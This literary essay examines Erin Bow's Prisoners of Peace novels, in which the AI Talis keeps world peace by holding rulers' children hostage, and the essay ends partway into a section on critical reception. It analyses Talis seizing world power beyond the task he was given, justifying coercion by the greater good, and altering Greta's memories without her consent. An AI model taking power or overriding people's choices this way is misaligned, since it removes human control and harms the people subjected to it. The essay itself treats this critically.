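# Erin Bow's The Scorpion Rules: an AI That Keeps the Peace by Holding Children Hostage

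## The two novels, their author and their story

*The Scorpion Rules* (2015) and *The Swan Riders* (2016) are young adult science fiction novels by Erin Bow, an American-born Canadian writer. They make up the two-book series Prisoners of Peace. Both take place about four hundred years from now, when an artificial intelligence called Talis rules the world and limits war by holding the children of rulers hostage. If a country goes to war, its ruler's child dies. Greta, who narrates the first novel, is a crown princess and one of the hostages.

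Margaret K. McElderry Books, an imprint of Simon & Schuster, published the first novel on 22 September 2015 and the second on 20 September 2016. Most of the trade reviews in TeachingBooks' *Book Resume for The Scorpion Rules by Erin Bow* recommend the first for readers aged 13 or 14 and up, and Kirkus Reviews (2016) gives 13 as the starting age for the sequel. Aippersbach's review *The Scorpion Rules* (2016) also recommends the first book for ages 13 and up, and specifies "older readers" because it contains several torture scenes and a non-graphic sex scene.

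### Erin Bow and the lost Aztec book

Bow trained as a particle physicist. She earned a physics degree at Creighton University in Omaha in 1995, and Nemertes' *Erin Bow*, a career profile, lists eighteen months of research at Los Alamos and at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. She started a doctorate but dropped out after a health crisis and, as she writes on her website, "somehow started writing books". Since then she has earned much of her living from science writing, including eleven years at the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics in Ontario.

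Bow's first books were poetry, which she still publishes under her maiden name, Erin Noteboom. She then wrote a memoir, followed by two fantasy novels for young readers, *Plain Kate* (2010) and *Sorrow's Knot* (2013). She changes genre with almost every project. In the online discussion *Erin Bow* (seanan, Bow and jonl, 2024), she described the two Prisoners of Peace novels as science fiction and political thriller, with a far future, a changed climate and "transhuman intelligences".

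*The Scorpion Rules* began as a historical novel. Bow told Publishers Weekly, the book trade magazine, that she was about 30,000 words into a story about the fall of the Aztec capital in 1521 when a thief took her computer, backup drive and notebook from her hand luggage. She lost the draft, but its sacrificial victim, someone "both royal and divine, chosen and doomed", stayed with her. With that figure in mind, she wrote a scene in which a class of young hostages sees a plume of dust on the horizon and knows that a rider is coming to execute one of them. That scene still opens the novel, though it is now set in the ruins of Saskatchewan, a prairie province in western Canada.

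Bow's first draft had the doomed princess but not Talis, the ruling AI. Her test readers wanted to know how anyone would get the nations of the world to cooperate with the hostage arrangement, and she invented Talis to explain it. Bow also changed the love story. She had planned for Greta to fall in love with Elián, the rebellious boy who joins the hostages, but found that the two had almost nothing in common.

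### The world Talis rules

In the history behind the novels, the polar ice caps melted and many countries vanished under the sea, according to SuperSummary's *The Scorpion Rules*, a full summary of the first book. Fresh water ran short, and the remaining countries fought over it. Forever Young Adult's *The Scorpion Rules*, a review, adds that humanity had driven itself to the edge of extinction by the time Talis took control.

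Accounts differ on whether anyone offered Talis that control. According to SuperSummary, a desperate United Nations gave Talis control and told it to keep the peace. In *Book review*, from ALA's GLBT Round Table, people give the AI the job of saving humanity, and it does the job by seizing power. Publishers Weekly's *The Scorpion Rules* (2015) likewise writes that Talis "took over the world". The two versions are compatible if people gave Talis the task and it took the power itself. Talis then used weapons in orbit to destroy cities, one for each new conflict according to SuperSummary. It began taking hostages after that, and the system has now run for centuries. Greta is a seventh-generation hostage.

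The United Nations survives, at least in name. Death sentences go out by its order and "by the will of Talis". Most of the old countries have broken up into smaller territories with shifting borders, but Greta's country, the Pan Polar Confederacy, is an exception. Children's Book Council's *The Scorpion Rules* describes it as a superpower formed out of present-day Canada. It holds the Great Lakes, one of the largest remaining stores of fresh water, and its neighbours to the south need water. Bow worked out far more of this world than the novels show. In the Publishers Weekly interview she mentioned a colony that harvests the floating plastic of the Pacific, and a Free State of Boston that turned to piracy as the sea rose.

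The novels call the hostages the Children of Peace. They grow up in Preceptures, isolated schools run by machines, and leave at eighteen if their countries have stayed out of war. They are then free to rule, and in time to send their own children as hostages. The Swan Riders are humans who serve Talis and the other AIs. They ride on horseback, wear wings of aluminium and feathers on a harness, deliver declarations of war, and lead the hostages of the warring countries to a place called the grey room. The hostages know only that nobody comes back from it.

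Life in Greta's Precepture, in Saskatchewan, resembles life in a monastery with a farm. The children grow vegetables, keep goats and read the Stoics, the ancient philosophers who taught calm acceptance of what one cannot change. They also memorize the Utterances, the collected sayings of Talis. Many of these are jokes, but people treat them much like scripture.

Greta says that the proctors, the machines that watch and punish the children, "might technically have been intelligent, but they weren't sentient". The Abbot, who heads the school, is a Class Two AI, which means that he was once human and has the full legal rights of a person. A human mind becomes a Class Two AI through a procedure called the upload, and many who attempt it do not survive. Talis is also a Class Two AI, and was once a man named Michael.

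### The plot of *The Scorpion Rules*

Simon & Schuster prints the first chapter in full on its page for *The Scorpion Rules*. In it, Greta and six classmates are in a lesson on the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, which set off the First World War. One of them, a nervous boy called Grego, sees the rider's dust. Greta believes the rider has come for her and for Sidney Carlow, the boy at the next desk. Sidney's father governs the Mississippi Delta Confederacy, which is desperate for Pan Polar water, and the two countries are close to war. Sidney takes Greta's hand while they wait.

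She is half right. The Delta has declared war, but on Tennessee and Kentucky. Greta feels "sick with joy" at the news that only Sidney will die. Sidney cannot take it in, because his father made the decision knowing that Sidney would die. The hostages all dread being dragged out screaming, and for a moment it looks as if Sidney will be. Greta touches his wrist and offers to walk with him, but he manages to walk without her. The others stand waiting until a bell tolls three times, and then the Abbot sends them out to garden.

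That war creates a new American state, the Cumberland Alliance, which must then supply a hostage. The hostage is Elián Palnik, the seventeen-year-old grandson of its leader, General Wilma Armenteros, and he arrives at the Precepture in chains. The others have had since early childhood to get used to the idea of dying. Greta has shared a room with her friend Da-Xia, or Xie, since she was five. (Greta is sixteen according to the Publishers Weekly interview, but almost eighteen according to one of the reviews in TeachingBooks.) Elián has had an ordinary free life, and when he fights, the proctors respond with electric shocks. He has to learn that the whole group suffers when one hostage disobeys.

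Greta at first thinks Elián is a fool. When he hints at an escape, she refuses, because she believes that the Preceptures are inescapable and that Talis punishes anyone who tries. But she has to watch what the machines do to him, and she is shocked that the Abbot, who has always been kind to her, is behind it. She stands up for Elián, and the machines punish her too. She discovers that Xie and Elián think about escape all the time, while the idea had never crossed her mind. She begins to have feelings for both of them, and she and Xie kiss.

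Then Cumberland, short of water, declares war on the Pan Polar Confederacy, so Greta and Elián must now die. The Abbot tells Greta there may be another way. The grey room has two doors, and the upload is behind the second.

Before any Swan Rider can carry out the sentence, Armenteros and her soldiers storm the Precepture. They want to rescue Elián and to use Greta against her mother, the Pan Polar queen. Grego is shot in the attack. Tolliver Burr, who has come with Armenteros, introduces himself to Greta as a communications specialist but turns out to be a torturer. He opens a video link to the queen, puts Greta's hands into an apple press and begins to crush them, hoping the queen will give up the water to make it stop.

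The Abbot's fate is less certain. In SuperSummary's account, Armenteros and Burr kill him when he refuses to cooperate, but none of the five reviews in TeachingBooks mentions his death. The order of events is also hard to determine, because SuperSummary puts his talk with Greta about the upload before the invasion, while the publisher's reading guide puts it just before chapter 20 and gives no chapter for the invasion.

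The torture ends when Talis arrives in the borrowed body of a young woman, one of his Swan Riders. He attacks the Cumberland troops and frees Greta. He speaks of the hostages as his own and seems sorry about Greta's hands. Elián's life is still forfeit for several reasons, including his grandmother's attack on a Precepture.

Greta finds a way out by offering to go through the upload and join Talis as an AI if he will spare Elián. One chapter opens with her saying, "Talis, I want you to kill me." The offer has some appeal for Talis, since few AIs are left and he is lonely. He accepts, but warns her that the procedure kills many people and that nobody survives it unwillingly. On Greta's last night as a human, Elián tells her that he loves her. She answers that she cares for him but loves Xie, and she spends the night with Xie.

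The upload works, and Elián goes free. Talis kills Armenteros for what she did and takes Greta towards the Red Mountains, the home of the AIs. The hostage system survives, and Greta, its most obedient hostage, has joined the side that runs it. Bow told Publishers Weekly that in most dystopias for teenagers, Elián would have been the hero who rebels against the system, but "This isn't that sort of book."

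### *The Swan Riders*

Bow had not planned a sequel. She told the blog Transmedia Mutts that she was most of the way through the first novel, writing the chapter in which Greta asks Talis to kill her, when she saw that its themes needed a book of their own. She sent the chapter to a friend, the novelist R. J. Anderson, to ask whether this was crazy. Anderson, who was very fond of Talis, told her to go ahead. The sequel took about three years, and for the first Bow worked on it in spare moments while editing *The Scorpion Rules*. She revised each strand of the story in a separate pass, and added the entire subplot about a Pan Polar rebellion only a few weeks before the copy edit.

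The second novel begins soon after Greta's upload, which has made her the first new AI in more than a century. Transmitters have silvered her fingertips and new receptors have changed the way she sees. The publisher compares her own memories to a single book in a vast library of instant knowledge. She still lives in her sixteen-year-old body, but the new equipment is burning it out. Talis's solution is for her to take over the body of a Swan Rider when her own fails, as he does. The publisher describes the Riders as "part army, part cult", loyal enough to give up their bodies to the AIs.

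The more urgent danger is to Greta's mind, because a new AI can go mad. As a remedy, Talis takes her on a journey across Saskatchewan on horseback, with an escort of Swan Riders. The country is strange and not quite as empty as it looks. Talis, who rules the world, is also travelling in a human body, so he can now be hurt. Kirkus Reviews notes that the attacks on him are emotional as well as physical. Other people want to change the world through Greta, and some of the Riders may be less loyal than they appear.

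The book's style reflects what the upload has done to Greta. Kirkus Reviews found the opening slow, almost stuck in small details, and judged this deliberate, because AIs in these novels dwell on minutiae and the narration slows as Greta loses her humanity. As she later begins to recover the qualities that made her human, the pace picks up and the voice changes.

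## Is peace worth the hostages?

The first novel ends with the hostage system intact. The book's main moral question is whether that system should survive, and the answer depends partly on exactly how its rules work.

### The rules

Fantasy Literature's *The Scorpion Rules by Erin Bow* quotes the novel's prologue, in which Talis recalls that humans were once killing each other so fast that "total extinction was looking possible". According to the review, war, disease and famine had cut the world's population by 75 per cent. Talis first tried to stop the wars by destroying cities from orbit.

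Goodreads' *The Scorpion Rules Quotes*, a page of lines from the novel, includes the passage "No, blowing up cities doesn't work, not in the long term." The threat has to be to something the people in charge will not give up, so Talis's first rule for stopping wars is "make it personal".

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, described the same difficulty in real wars. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, he distinguishes brute force, which means taking what you want, from coercion, which means threatening pain until someone else gives way. Pain that coerces one person may not move another. The bombs that fell on London in 1940 terrified Londoners, but for Churchill they mainly made the city less efficient, and a few casualties were not going to change his decisions. Hostages avoid this problem because the pain falls on the person who decides. Schelling calls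 them "the power to hurt in its purest form", and cites Genghis Khan, who made captive women, children and favourite sons march ahead of his army as the first victims of any resistance.

Talis therefore takes a child from every ruler (a grandchild in Elián's case) and kills the hostage if the country goes to war. Robert J. Wiersema's review of *The Scorpion Rules* in *Quill and Quire* (2015) notes that the penalty covers the children of "both the aggressor and the aggrieved", and Reading the End's *The Scorpion Rules, Erin Bow* (2015) adds that Talis permits no exceptions. Wiersema adds that even after her release at eighteen, Greta could not take the throne until she had an heir to replace her in the Precepture. Talis also limits the weapons countries may use, according to Brightdreamer's Book Reviews' *The Scorpion Rules*.

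The oddest of these rules is the one that kills the attacked country's hostage. Schelling argues that a threat works only if the person under threat is assured that obedience will avert the pain. A ruler whose neighbour attacks without provocation has no such assurance. The rule may still be useful to Talis. It saves him from judging who started a war, and it gives both rulers a reason to settle a quarrel early, since a country that refuses every compromise endangers its own hostage too. But a ruler who can bear to lose a child can also use the rule as a weapon, because declaring war kills the enemy's child as well.

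### Talis's case

Talis can defend the system by pointing to the wars before it. If those wars killed most of humanity and were about to kill the rest, a system that kills a few children for each war is a very large improvement. Most hostages live, if their countries stay at peace. Brightdreamer's reviewer, who did not much like the book, grants that nobody can argue with the results, since the planet is slowly recovering and its people no longer threaten to wipe themselves out.

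His second argument is about fairness, since rulers have usually sent other people's children to die while their own stayed safe. Emilie Coulter writes in Shelf Awareness that, by Talis's logic, leaders should have "a little skin in the game". The publisher's reading guide asks about a related issue, the "morality of altitude", meaning that pilots and drone operators can kill people without looking them in the eye. Talis's rule takes that distance away from rulers, because they know the name and face of at least one person a war will kill.

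Sidney, one of the system's victims, gives the clearest defence of it. In the opening lesson, while the Swan Rider approaches, he tells the class that the First World War "is exactly the kind of stupid-ass war that would never happen today". He asks whether Tsar Nicholas II would really have fought for "a meaningless alliance" if someone had held his children hostage and would shoot them in the head if he did. The Bolsheviks did shoot Nicholas and his whole family in 1918, after the war had helped to bring down his throne. But nobody had threatened him with his children's deaths in 1914, and Talis's system exists to make that threat to every ruler in advance.

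Minutes later Sidney learns that his own father has chosen war, even though it means Sidney's death. Sidney's argument still has some force, because one failure is little evidence of how many wars the threat has prevented. But the failure shows that the threat can fail even with a father who knows exactly what will happen.

Several readers found Talis's case uncomfortably persuasive. Kirkus Reviews thought that Talis ["may not be a bad supreme ruler"]. Pooled Ink's *The Scorpion Rules* (2015) condemns what Talis does, but finds the logic behind most of his major decisions hard to dispute, and calls this "rather terrifying". The argument about fairness is the weaker of the two, because a ruler who goes to war risks grief, while the child held hostage risks death.

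### Two scorpions in a bottle

The title comes from J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, Oppenheimer (1953) expected that the United States and the Soviet Union would soon each be able to destroy the other's civilization. He likened them to "two scorpions in a bottle", each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. The essay appeared in *Foreign Affairs* and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in July 1953. His collection *The Open Mind* (1955) dates the original lecture to February 1953.

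In Talis's retelling, the man who invented the atomic bomb said that "keeping peace through deterrence was like keeping two scorpions in one bottle". Oppenheimer was describing a danger, not a way to keep the peace. He wrote that the prospect "does not tend to make for serenity", and he feared that the weapons would multiply much faster than political relations could improve. He wanted the American government to tell its public the rough facts about the arms race, consult its allies, and improve the country's defences, partly so that it would be free to negotiate if a chance came.

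Talis shares some of this gloom. He says the scorpions know that they cannot sting without getting stung, but this doesn't stop them. He describes his own part: "All I did was invent the bottle."

In Oppenheimer's bottle, only the two scorpions can sting, and either would lose its own life by doing so. In the novel, Talis decides the penalty, his servants carry it out, and the child who dies has attacked nobody. A question in the reading guide is whether "rules" in the title is a noun or a verb. The title can mean the rules that Talis imposes on the scorpions, or it can mean that a scorpion rules, which would make Talis a scorpion too.

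### When the threat fails

A simple calculation shows where a threat of this kind stops working. Suppose that a ruler compares what a war would gain with what it would probably cost. The threat deters the ruler when

chance that Talis carries it out × loss if he does > gain from the war.

The numbers below are invented, and the units are arbitrary. The ruler counts the death of the hostage as a loss of 50.

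| Situation | Gain from war | Chance the hostage dies | Chance × loss | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarrel over a border | 10 | 1 | 50 | Yes |
| A country running out of water | 60 | 1 | 50 | No |
| A border quarrel, but the ruler can probably seize the hostages | 10 | 0.1 | 5 | No |

Real rulers do not put a number on a child, and some would not trade one for any gain. The calculation still shows two different ways the system can fail. A country can need something so badly that even the certain loss of the child does not stop it, or a ruler can find a way to make the loss unlikely. In the third row, Talis would have to raise the loss above 100 to deter even a minor war.

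Cumberland needs water badly enough to declare war. Greta's summary of the earlier quarrel between her country and Sidney's would fit this one too: "They were desperate, and we were firm." Cumberland also raids the Precepture to save Elián, which would spare General Armenteros the penalty for going to war. The raid turns Greta, a hostage who was supposed to prevent the war, into a weapon in it. One speaker in the novel identifies this flaw in the hostage system, saying "You made tools of us" and adding that anyone may use a tool.

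The timing of the attack also makes sense. Once Armenteros has declared war, Elián will die whatever she does next, so the threat against him no longer restrains her. Schelling observes that the prospect of certain death gives a person no choice, and a line in chapter 11 makes much the same point: "You must leave him something to lose." Talis can still threaten her life and her cities, but he had already found those threats insufficient before he began taking hostages.

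### The case against

Elián refuses the role Talis has given him rather than arguing with Talis about numbers. "Hi. I'm Spartacus, and I'm here to lead you in a slave revolt," he announces, comparing himself to the gladiator who led an uprising against Rome, and he gets a painful electric shock for it. He sees the hostages as prisoners and thinks their politeness about it is part of the problem.

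Aippersbach writes that the peace "is bought with the lives of children who never chose to be sacrifices". Their parents could have chosen to give up power, but Greta had no choice, and machines monitor nearly every word she speaks.

Greta's acceptance of the system is therefore poor evidence in its favour. Wiersema notes that some of the hostages have suffered torture and accepted it as part of their "training". When Greta refuses to escape with Elián, she is right that the risk is enormous, but her teachers have also spent more than a decade making sure that she would refuse. In *I AM NOT OKAY!* (2020), Romantic Parvenu's reviewer recognizes this conditioning from her own evangelical Christian childhood. She learned to expect that someone would one day demand that she renounce her god, and to be ready to die a horrific death instead. She calls it barbaric to condition children like this.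 She also points out that hostages who survive are not really free, because those who reach adulthood must send a child to take the empty place.

Bow doubts arguments from the greater good. She told Publishers Weekly that nearly everyone in the story acts for the greater good, Talis included, and that "Almost everything horrible in the world is justified in that fashion." She said heroism is to some extent a reaction against this, and that the good things we do are "largely personal". Talis also starts from personal attachment, but he uses parents' love to control them. Bow's remark is a reason to scrutinize anyone who uses the greater good to excuse killing, but it does not prove Talis wrong, because many ordinary decisions, such as quarantines, rest on the same argument.

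The interviewer also asked whether Bow, in Talis's world, would send a child as a hostage in exchange for power. As a mother, she found it hard to think about the question abstractly. She thought she would be more like Elián's family and refuse to raise her children in the tradition: "Someone would have to come and get them." The hereditary monarchs, by contrast, have come to see the practice as normal over centuries. She thought this was also why Greta mistakes Elián's freedom for stupidity.

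### Does the system keep the peace?

Humanity has survived for four centuries under Talis, and the story suggests that the hostages have had some effect. Greta is a seventh-generation hostage, so someone in each of the six previous generations lived long enough to have a child. But two wars begin in the first novel. Brightdreamer's reviewer concludes that the system limits how far wars spread and how long they last, but does not end them. Giarratano (2015), in *The cost of war*, is more pessimistic and thinks the book raises the question of whether humans will ever stop their destruction when even the hostage system "is not enough of a deterrent".

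It is also hard to tell how much of the peace is due to the hostages. Talis still has the orbital weapons, and without them few rulers would hand over a child. The evidence that the weapons alone would not keep the peace is Talis's own account of his early years in power, which is not neutral.

Brightdreamer's reviewer doubts that holding children hostage would deter real leaders, finding it hard to imagine them hesitating to declare war even if a member of their family would die. This is a guess about character, and leaders surely differ. The reviewer's more damaging objection is that people just outside the official power structure often push for wars because they make money from them. These people have no child in a Precepture, so their loss in the calculation above is zero. Talis could also demand hostages from ministers, generals and arms makers, but he would then be holding many more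 children, and each war would kill more of them.

### Was another peace possible?

Coulter asks in a review whether there might be another way to keep the peace, and easing the water shortage might be one. The hostage system penalizes war but doesn't relieve the shortage. In the invented example, a treaty that gave the dry country some water would make the threat work again by cutting that country's gain from war from 60 to 40. Talis has the power to impose such a treaty, since he could order the Pan Polar Confederacy to share the Great Lakes as easily as he orders it to hand over its princess.

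In Talis's defence, someone would have to enforce the treaty, and in a drier world there may not be enough water to satisfy everyone. The threat to both sides' hostages also pushes countries to make such deals themselves, and it gave Greta's mother a strong reason to offer Cumberland something. Still, none of this shows that Talis needs to threaten children in particular.

Oppenheimer's essay contains an older version of the problem. He quotes Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war when the atomic bombs fell on Japan, who wrote that there could be no "Lasting peace and freedom" until the world reached "the necessary government of the whole". Talis provides a government of the whole and a good deal of peace, but not the freedom Stimson expected to come with it.

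The passage of time weakens Talis's case too. An emergency as serious as near-extinction can excuse measures that would otherwise be monstrous, but four hundred years later the system is an institution with its own schools and customs. To justify it now, Talis has to show that the danger would return without it, and it is hard to see how anyone could test that while he remains in charge.

### Killing some to save many

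Even if the system works and nothing gentler would, philosophers disagree about whether that would justify it. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Ursula Le Guin's "The Ones who Walk Away from Omelas"* (2022) explains the disagreement using Le Guin's short story, in which a city's happiness depends on keeping one child locked up in misery. Consequentialists hold that the best action is the one that creates the most good. Utilitarians, who count happiness as the good, would have to call imprisoning the child right if it produced more happiness overall. Some people take this as proof that utilitarianism is false. Deontologists hold that we ought to obey certain moral rules even when breaking them would produce better results.

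Unlike Le Guin's child, most of the hostages come out alive, which helps Talis's case. Schelling gives a reason not to make too much of this: the best threats are those that nobody has to carry out, and violence of that kind "can look clean, even merciful". A kidnapping is still violent when the family pays and the victim comes home unharmed. Greta lives under a sentence of death throughout her childhood, whether or not a Swan Rider ever comes for her.

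Another difference that counts against Talis is that killing Sidney will not stop the war, which his father has already declared. His death is useful only because other rulers will hear of it and believe the threat to their own children. A consequentialist can accept that if it prevents enough future wars. For a deontologist, killing an innocent person to send a message to someone else is close to the worst thing one can do to a person. Some deontologists allow exceptions even to the rule against this when the alternative is a catastrophe. They might excuse Talis for taking the first hostages and still condemn him for taking the seventh generation of them.

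### What Greta's choice settles

In Greta's bargain, she goes through the upload and Talis spares Elián. This avoids the main objection to the system because she offers her own life, knowing the risk, for a particular person. Aippersbach observes that Greta can see and exploit Talis's weakness because she recognizes how much the hostages care for each other. Talis built his system on personal attachment, and this is the first time she uses it against him.

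Her consent is limited, however, because Cumberland's declaration of war has already condemned her, and refusing the upload would not give her an ordinary life. The bargain also changes the outcome for only one other hostage. Talis's rules permit no exceptions, but he has now made one, and a future ruler might hope for another. He kills Armenteros, perhaps partly to discourage that hope. The deal gives Cumberland no water, and under the rules Armenteros's successor must give Talis a child as a hostage.

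## What kind of mind Talis is

Greta can bargain with Talis because he is lonely. He used to be human, so his loneliness is less odd than it would be in a calculating machine. Bow's novels also use "AI" for very different kinds of mind that were never human.

### Intelligent but not sentient

Greta accepts that the proctors may be intelligent but denies that they are sentient, and the publisher's reading guide includes a question about the difference. Sentience usually means the ability to feel. A proctor can detect disobedience and give a child an electric shock, but if Greta is right, it feels no pleasure or regret.

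Brother Delta, the machine that teaches the history lesson in chapter 1, is harder to classify. Delta whirs and clicks, scolds Sidney for swearing, and then concedes that "this is a stressful situation". A few minutes after Sidney goes to the grey room, Delta tries to resume the lesson on the First World War. The Abbot says, "Never mind, Delta." He tips down the screen that serves as his face, tints it a soft grey, and waits with the children for the bell.

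The Abbot, who was once human, understands what the children have just lost. Wiersema describes him as "an AI with a very human temperament". Mike Finn writes in his blog review that Greta cares as much for the Abbot, her jailer and mentor, as for her own mother. The Abbot's kindness seems real, but he also brings the Swan Rider to the classroom door and is responsible for the shocks that Elián suffers.

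Talis, like the Abbot, is an AI who was once human. School Library Journal gives his human name as Michael Talis and describes him as an idealist who "wanted to save the world". Because engineers did not build or train him from nothing, some of his flaws may date from his human life.

The reviewer at Writing YA, a blog about young adult books, connects the novel to an older science fiction question: whether an "emotionally impartial entity" would govern humans better than they govern themselves. The reviewer doubts that people could make such an entity, because whatever they create may reflect their flaws as well as their ideals. The reviewer finds Talis "in many ways all too human". Talis was once human, so he could have brought his own flaws with him.

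### "Expanded my portfolio a bit"

Reviewers disagree about whether anyone gave Talis, who was once a man named Michael, power over the world. Wiersema and SuperSummary say the United Nations appointed him. Jessica (2015), in *Lackluster finish mars strong start in Erin Bow's 'Scorpion Rules'*, writes only that he "was tasked with bringing peace" and began by bringing destruction. According to the review from ALA's GLBT Round Table, the world "developed" Talis, which is misleading unless it refers to Michael's upload.

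Talis tells it differently in the prologue, which Fantasy Literature quotes. He first says that it was his job to stop humans from killing each other, then corrects himself: "I sort of took it upon myself. Expanded my portfolio a bit." Since a portfolio is an official's set of duties, the joke suggests that he already had some smaller job. His correction is also good evidence that the United Nations didn't simply put him in charge of the world, because a ruler with a proper appointment would have every reason to mention it.

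Talis expanded his job in stages, from seizing weapons to destroying cities to taking hostages, and he has kept it for four centuries. He understood the job he was given and decided that he needed to run the world to do it.

Talis also excuses his seizure of power with a joke. He says AIs have a "built-in tendency to take over the world" and asks whether people learned nothing from *The Terminator*, the 1984 film in which a military computer network called Skynet turns on humanity. The joke makes it sound like an instinct that all AIs share. But Michael wanted to save the world while he was still human, so at least his ambition did not come from becoming an AI.

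### Jokes as scripture

According to Writing YA, the prologue is an excerpt from the "Holy Utterances". The Utterances let Bow introduce Talis's voice long before he appears in person. They also show how his subjects treat his words, since the hostages study as scripture remarks he apparently made as jokes.

In chapter 1, just after Sidney's death, Greta remembers one of Talis's best-known sayings, "I'm not a cruel man." She adds that people rarely quote the next part, "I mean, technically I'm not a man at all." The first part alone reassures people about their ruler, but the second takes that reassurance back by leaving open whether he is cruel. By leaving it out, his followers have made him sound more solemn and kinder than he was.

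Dragonfly, a website about environmental fiction, quotes another Utterance in its entry on the novel. In it, Talis observes that the world is at peace and asks whether it is too much to expect "the odd princess" to have a hard day in return. Greta is a princess who knows the Utterances by heart, so she has presumably had to memorize this joke about her own death.

The old references are clues to his past. In a Goodreads line that is almost certainly his, Talis passes on a lesson "from my youth, from a sage called the Road Runner", that you can walk off a cliff and the air will hold you as long as you don't look down. The Road Runner is a cartoon bird, and a machine built to run the world would not have spent its youth on cartoons. Tadiana Jones, a reviewer at Fantasy Literature, at first found Talis improbably sarcastic for an artificial intelligence, but thought his history fully explained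 it.

Talis makes threats in the same tone. "Stop the press," he says, apparently to halt the apple press that is crushing Greta's hands. He pauses to enjoy having found a use for the old newspaper phrase, then threatens to put heads on pikes. When Elián remarks that murder doesn't look all that hard, Talis smiles and answers, "we'll see how hard I can make it." Jana Nyman, the other reviewer at Fantasy Literature, found the Utterances especially entertaining "because it's not my life at risk".

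### A talking cat with orbital weapons

Bow did not plan Talis. She created him to answer a question from her test readers, and she told Publishers Weekly that she wasn't sure where his personality came from. Her first novel, *Plain Kate*, has a talking cat, and she described Talis as "like the talking cat with orbital weapons". On her Goodreads profile, she writes that she thinks cats can talk but "don't find us worthy", which is close to how Talis treats most people.

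The comparison explains his charm better than his motives. Answering a reader on the same profile, Bow said she prefers villains who could pass for heroes gone wrong to those who simply want power or to watch the world burn. Real people, she said, do not destroy a city "just for kicks and mustache wax". They have reasons, even if wrong ones. She was discussing Linay, the villain of *Plain Kate*, but ended the answer with "And don't get me started on Talis." Linay acts out of grief and a wish to save his sister. The book's heroine recognizes her own feelings in him and also thinks somebody has to stop him, and Bow sees no contradiction there.

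### Dictator or lonely man

Aippersbach calls Talis "once human, now entirely artificial" and a "ruthless dictator". If he is only that, everything he does should serve the hostage system. Finn agrees that he is ruthless and says he "barely remembers what it meant to be human", but also finds him "capable of great compassion". The end of the first novel partly supports both readings.

Talis comes to the Precepture in the body of a young woman, one of his Swan Riders. Using a servant's body this way plainly shows that he regards people as equipment. His rescue of Greta is also coldly practical, because the hostages lose their value to him if anyone with an army can seize one and torture her for water. SuperSummary nevertheless describes him as "strangely paternal" in this scene because he calls the hostages his. But an owner would also call them his, so the word is weak evidence of paternal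 feeling.

His regret about Greta's hands is harder to explain as policy. His rules have already condemned her to death, and the threat to other rulers is just as strong whether or not he feels sorry for her. He loves drama and could be putting on a show, but he would gain very little by it.

The bargain is the best evidence that Talis is lonely. To gain a new AI, he spares a boy whom his rules condemn, even though those rules frighten people partly because he allows no exceptions. A calculating dictator might well want a new AI, particularly one who was heir to a superpower, but loneliness explains why Talis makes an exception to get her. Nobody survives the upload unwillingly, so he cannot threaten her into becoming his companion the way he can threaten a queen into handing over her daughter.

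Reading Talis as a lonely man therefore explains more of the ending than reading him as a pure calculator, but it doesn't make him any safer to live under. He kills Armenteros and keeps the hostage system, and if he really is attached to the children, he has been sending children he cares about to the grey room for centuries.

### What the upload does to Greta

Greta narrates *The Swan Riders* as an AI, so readers see a change like Michael's from her point of view. Bow's novels treat the upload as a kind of death. Greta asks Talis to kill her, and Kirkus Reviews describes her as "tortured and killed, then remade". The law counts a Class Two AI as a person, but this does not settle whether Greta is still the same person.

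The machinery is burning out Greta's body, and her memory is just as dangerous. Literary Treats' *The Swan Riders, Erin Bow* (2016) explains that AIs remember everything perfectly, so when they remember an experience they relive it at full strength. Greta's memories include the apple press. Lindsay, a reader reviewing the sequel on Goodreads' *The Swan Riders*, calls the resulting breakdown "skinning" and describes it as a cascade failure, in which one fault sets off the next.

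Talis treats Greta by entering her mind and cutting out parts of her memory. He means it kindly, and it may save her, but she says afterwards, "He took it, and I didn't say he could." Literary Treats sees an uncomfortable parallel with rape in this and other scenes. Talis treats the world the same way, deciding what will save people and doing it without asking them.

The treatment leaves Greta colder. In one scene Elián points out that the old Greta would not have stood back and watched someone get hurt. She replies, logically, that she was outnumbered. He says that wouldn't have stopped her before. The reviewer at Literary Treats was disturbed that she hadn't noticed the change herself after so long inside Greta's head. Lindsay writes that Greta spends part of the book "as a psychopath".

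Kirkus Reviews connects the slow, detailed narration of these chapters with Greta's fading humanity. Veronique, another Goodreads reviewer, suggests that Greta concentrates on little things to keep herself centred, because reliving a memory could kill her. Both can be true if concentrating on details protects Greta from her past but also makes her lose touch with the people in it.

This makes it harder to attribute Talis's faults simply to Michael. Greta gave up her human life to save a friend, yet soon afterwards she can watch someone suffer and calculate the odds. Talis's removal of her memories caused some of the damage, so it is hard to say how much the upload alone would have changed her. But if someone so caring can change so quickly, Michael may have changed a great deal in four centuries. He could have kept his wish to save the world but lost much of the feeling that would have limited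 what he did for it. Greta does recover the qualities that made her human, which suggests that the loss need not be permanent.

### Talis in Rachel's body

Talis's plan for Greta's failing body depends on the Swan Riders, who have agreed to let the AIs use their bodies. The publisher calls them partly a cult, which raises the question of how freely they agreed. In the sequel, Talis uses the body of a Rider called Rachel. Her partner, Francis Xavier, is also a Rider, and has to watch an AI move the body of the woman he loves. Literary Treats says his reactions make what the Riders sacrifice for their loyalty tangible.

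Living in Rachel's body also exposes Talis to injury, and events force him to confront whatever is left of his humanity. Literary Treats calls this a "semi-reversal" of Greta's story, since she is becoming less human while he regains some of his humanity. Bow adds interludes from his point of view and flashbacks to his life as Michael. School Library Journal finds the result "disturbingly likable".

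Later in the book a second copy of Talis appears, called Two. Laura, a Goodreads reviewer who found this confusing, explains that they are the same AI with different experiences. Lindsay thinks Two is there to show, by contrast, how far the first Talis has changed. If the copies began alike, their differences must come from what has happened to each since. Talis's hardness would then be partly a result of his experiences rather than permanently fixed by the upload.

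Greta deserves some of the credit. Lindsay enjoys "the graceful way that Greta punctures his self-importance" in both books. Few others could have done this, because Talis's subjects were afraid of him and he had not had a new AI for company in over a century.

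## How critics and readers received the books

Reviewers disagreed about whether Talis is a tyrant, but most enjoyed him as a character. The trade press, which reviews books largely for librarians and booksellers, reviewed *The Scorpion Rules* warmly. Ordinary readers were more divided. Aippersbach, who blogged about the novel a year before reviewing it for the Canadian journal *CM*, called its Goodreads reviews "wildly divergent" and suspected that some people had missed the point.

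### The trade reviews

| Review | Date | What the reviewer praised |
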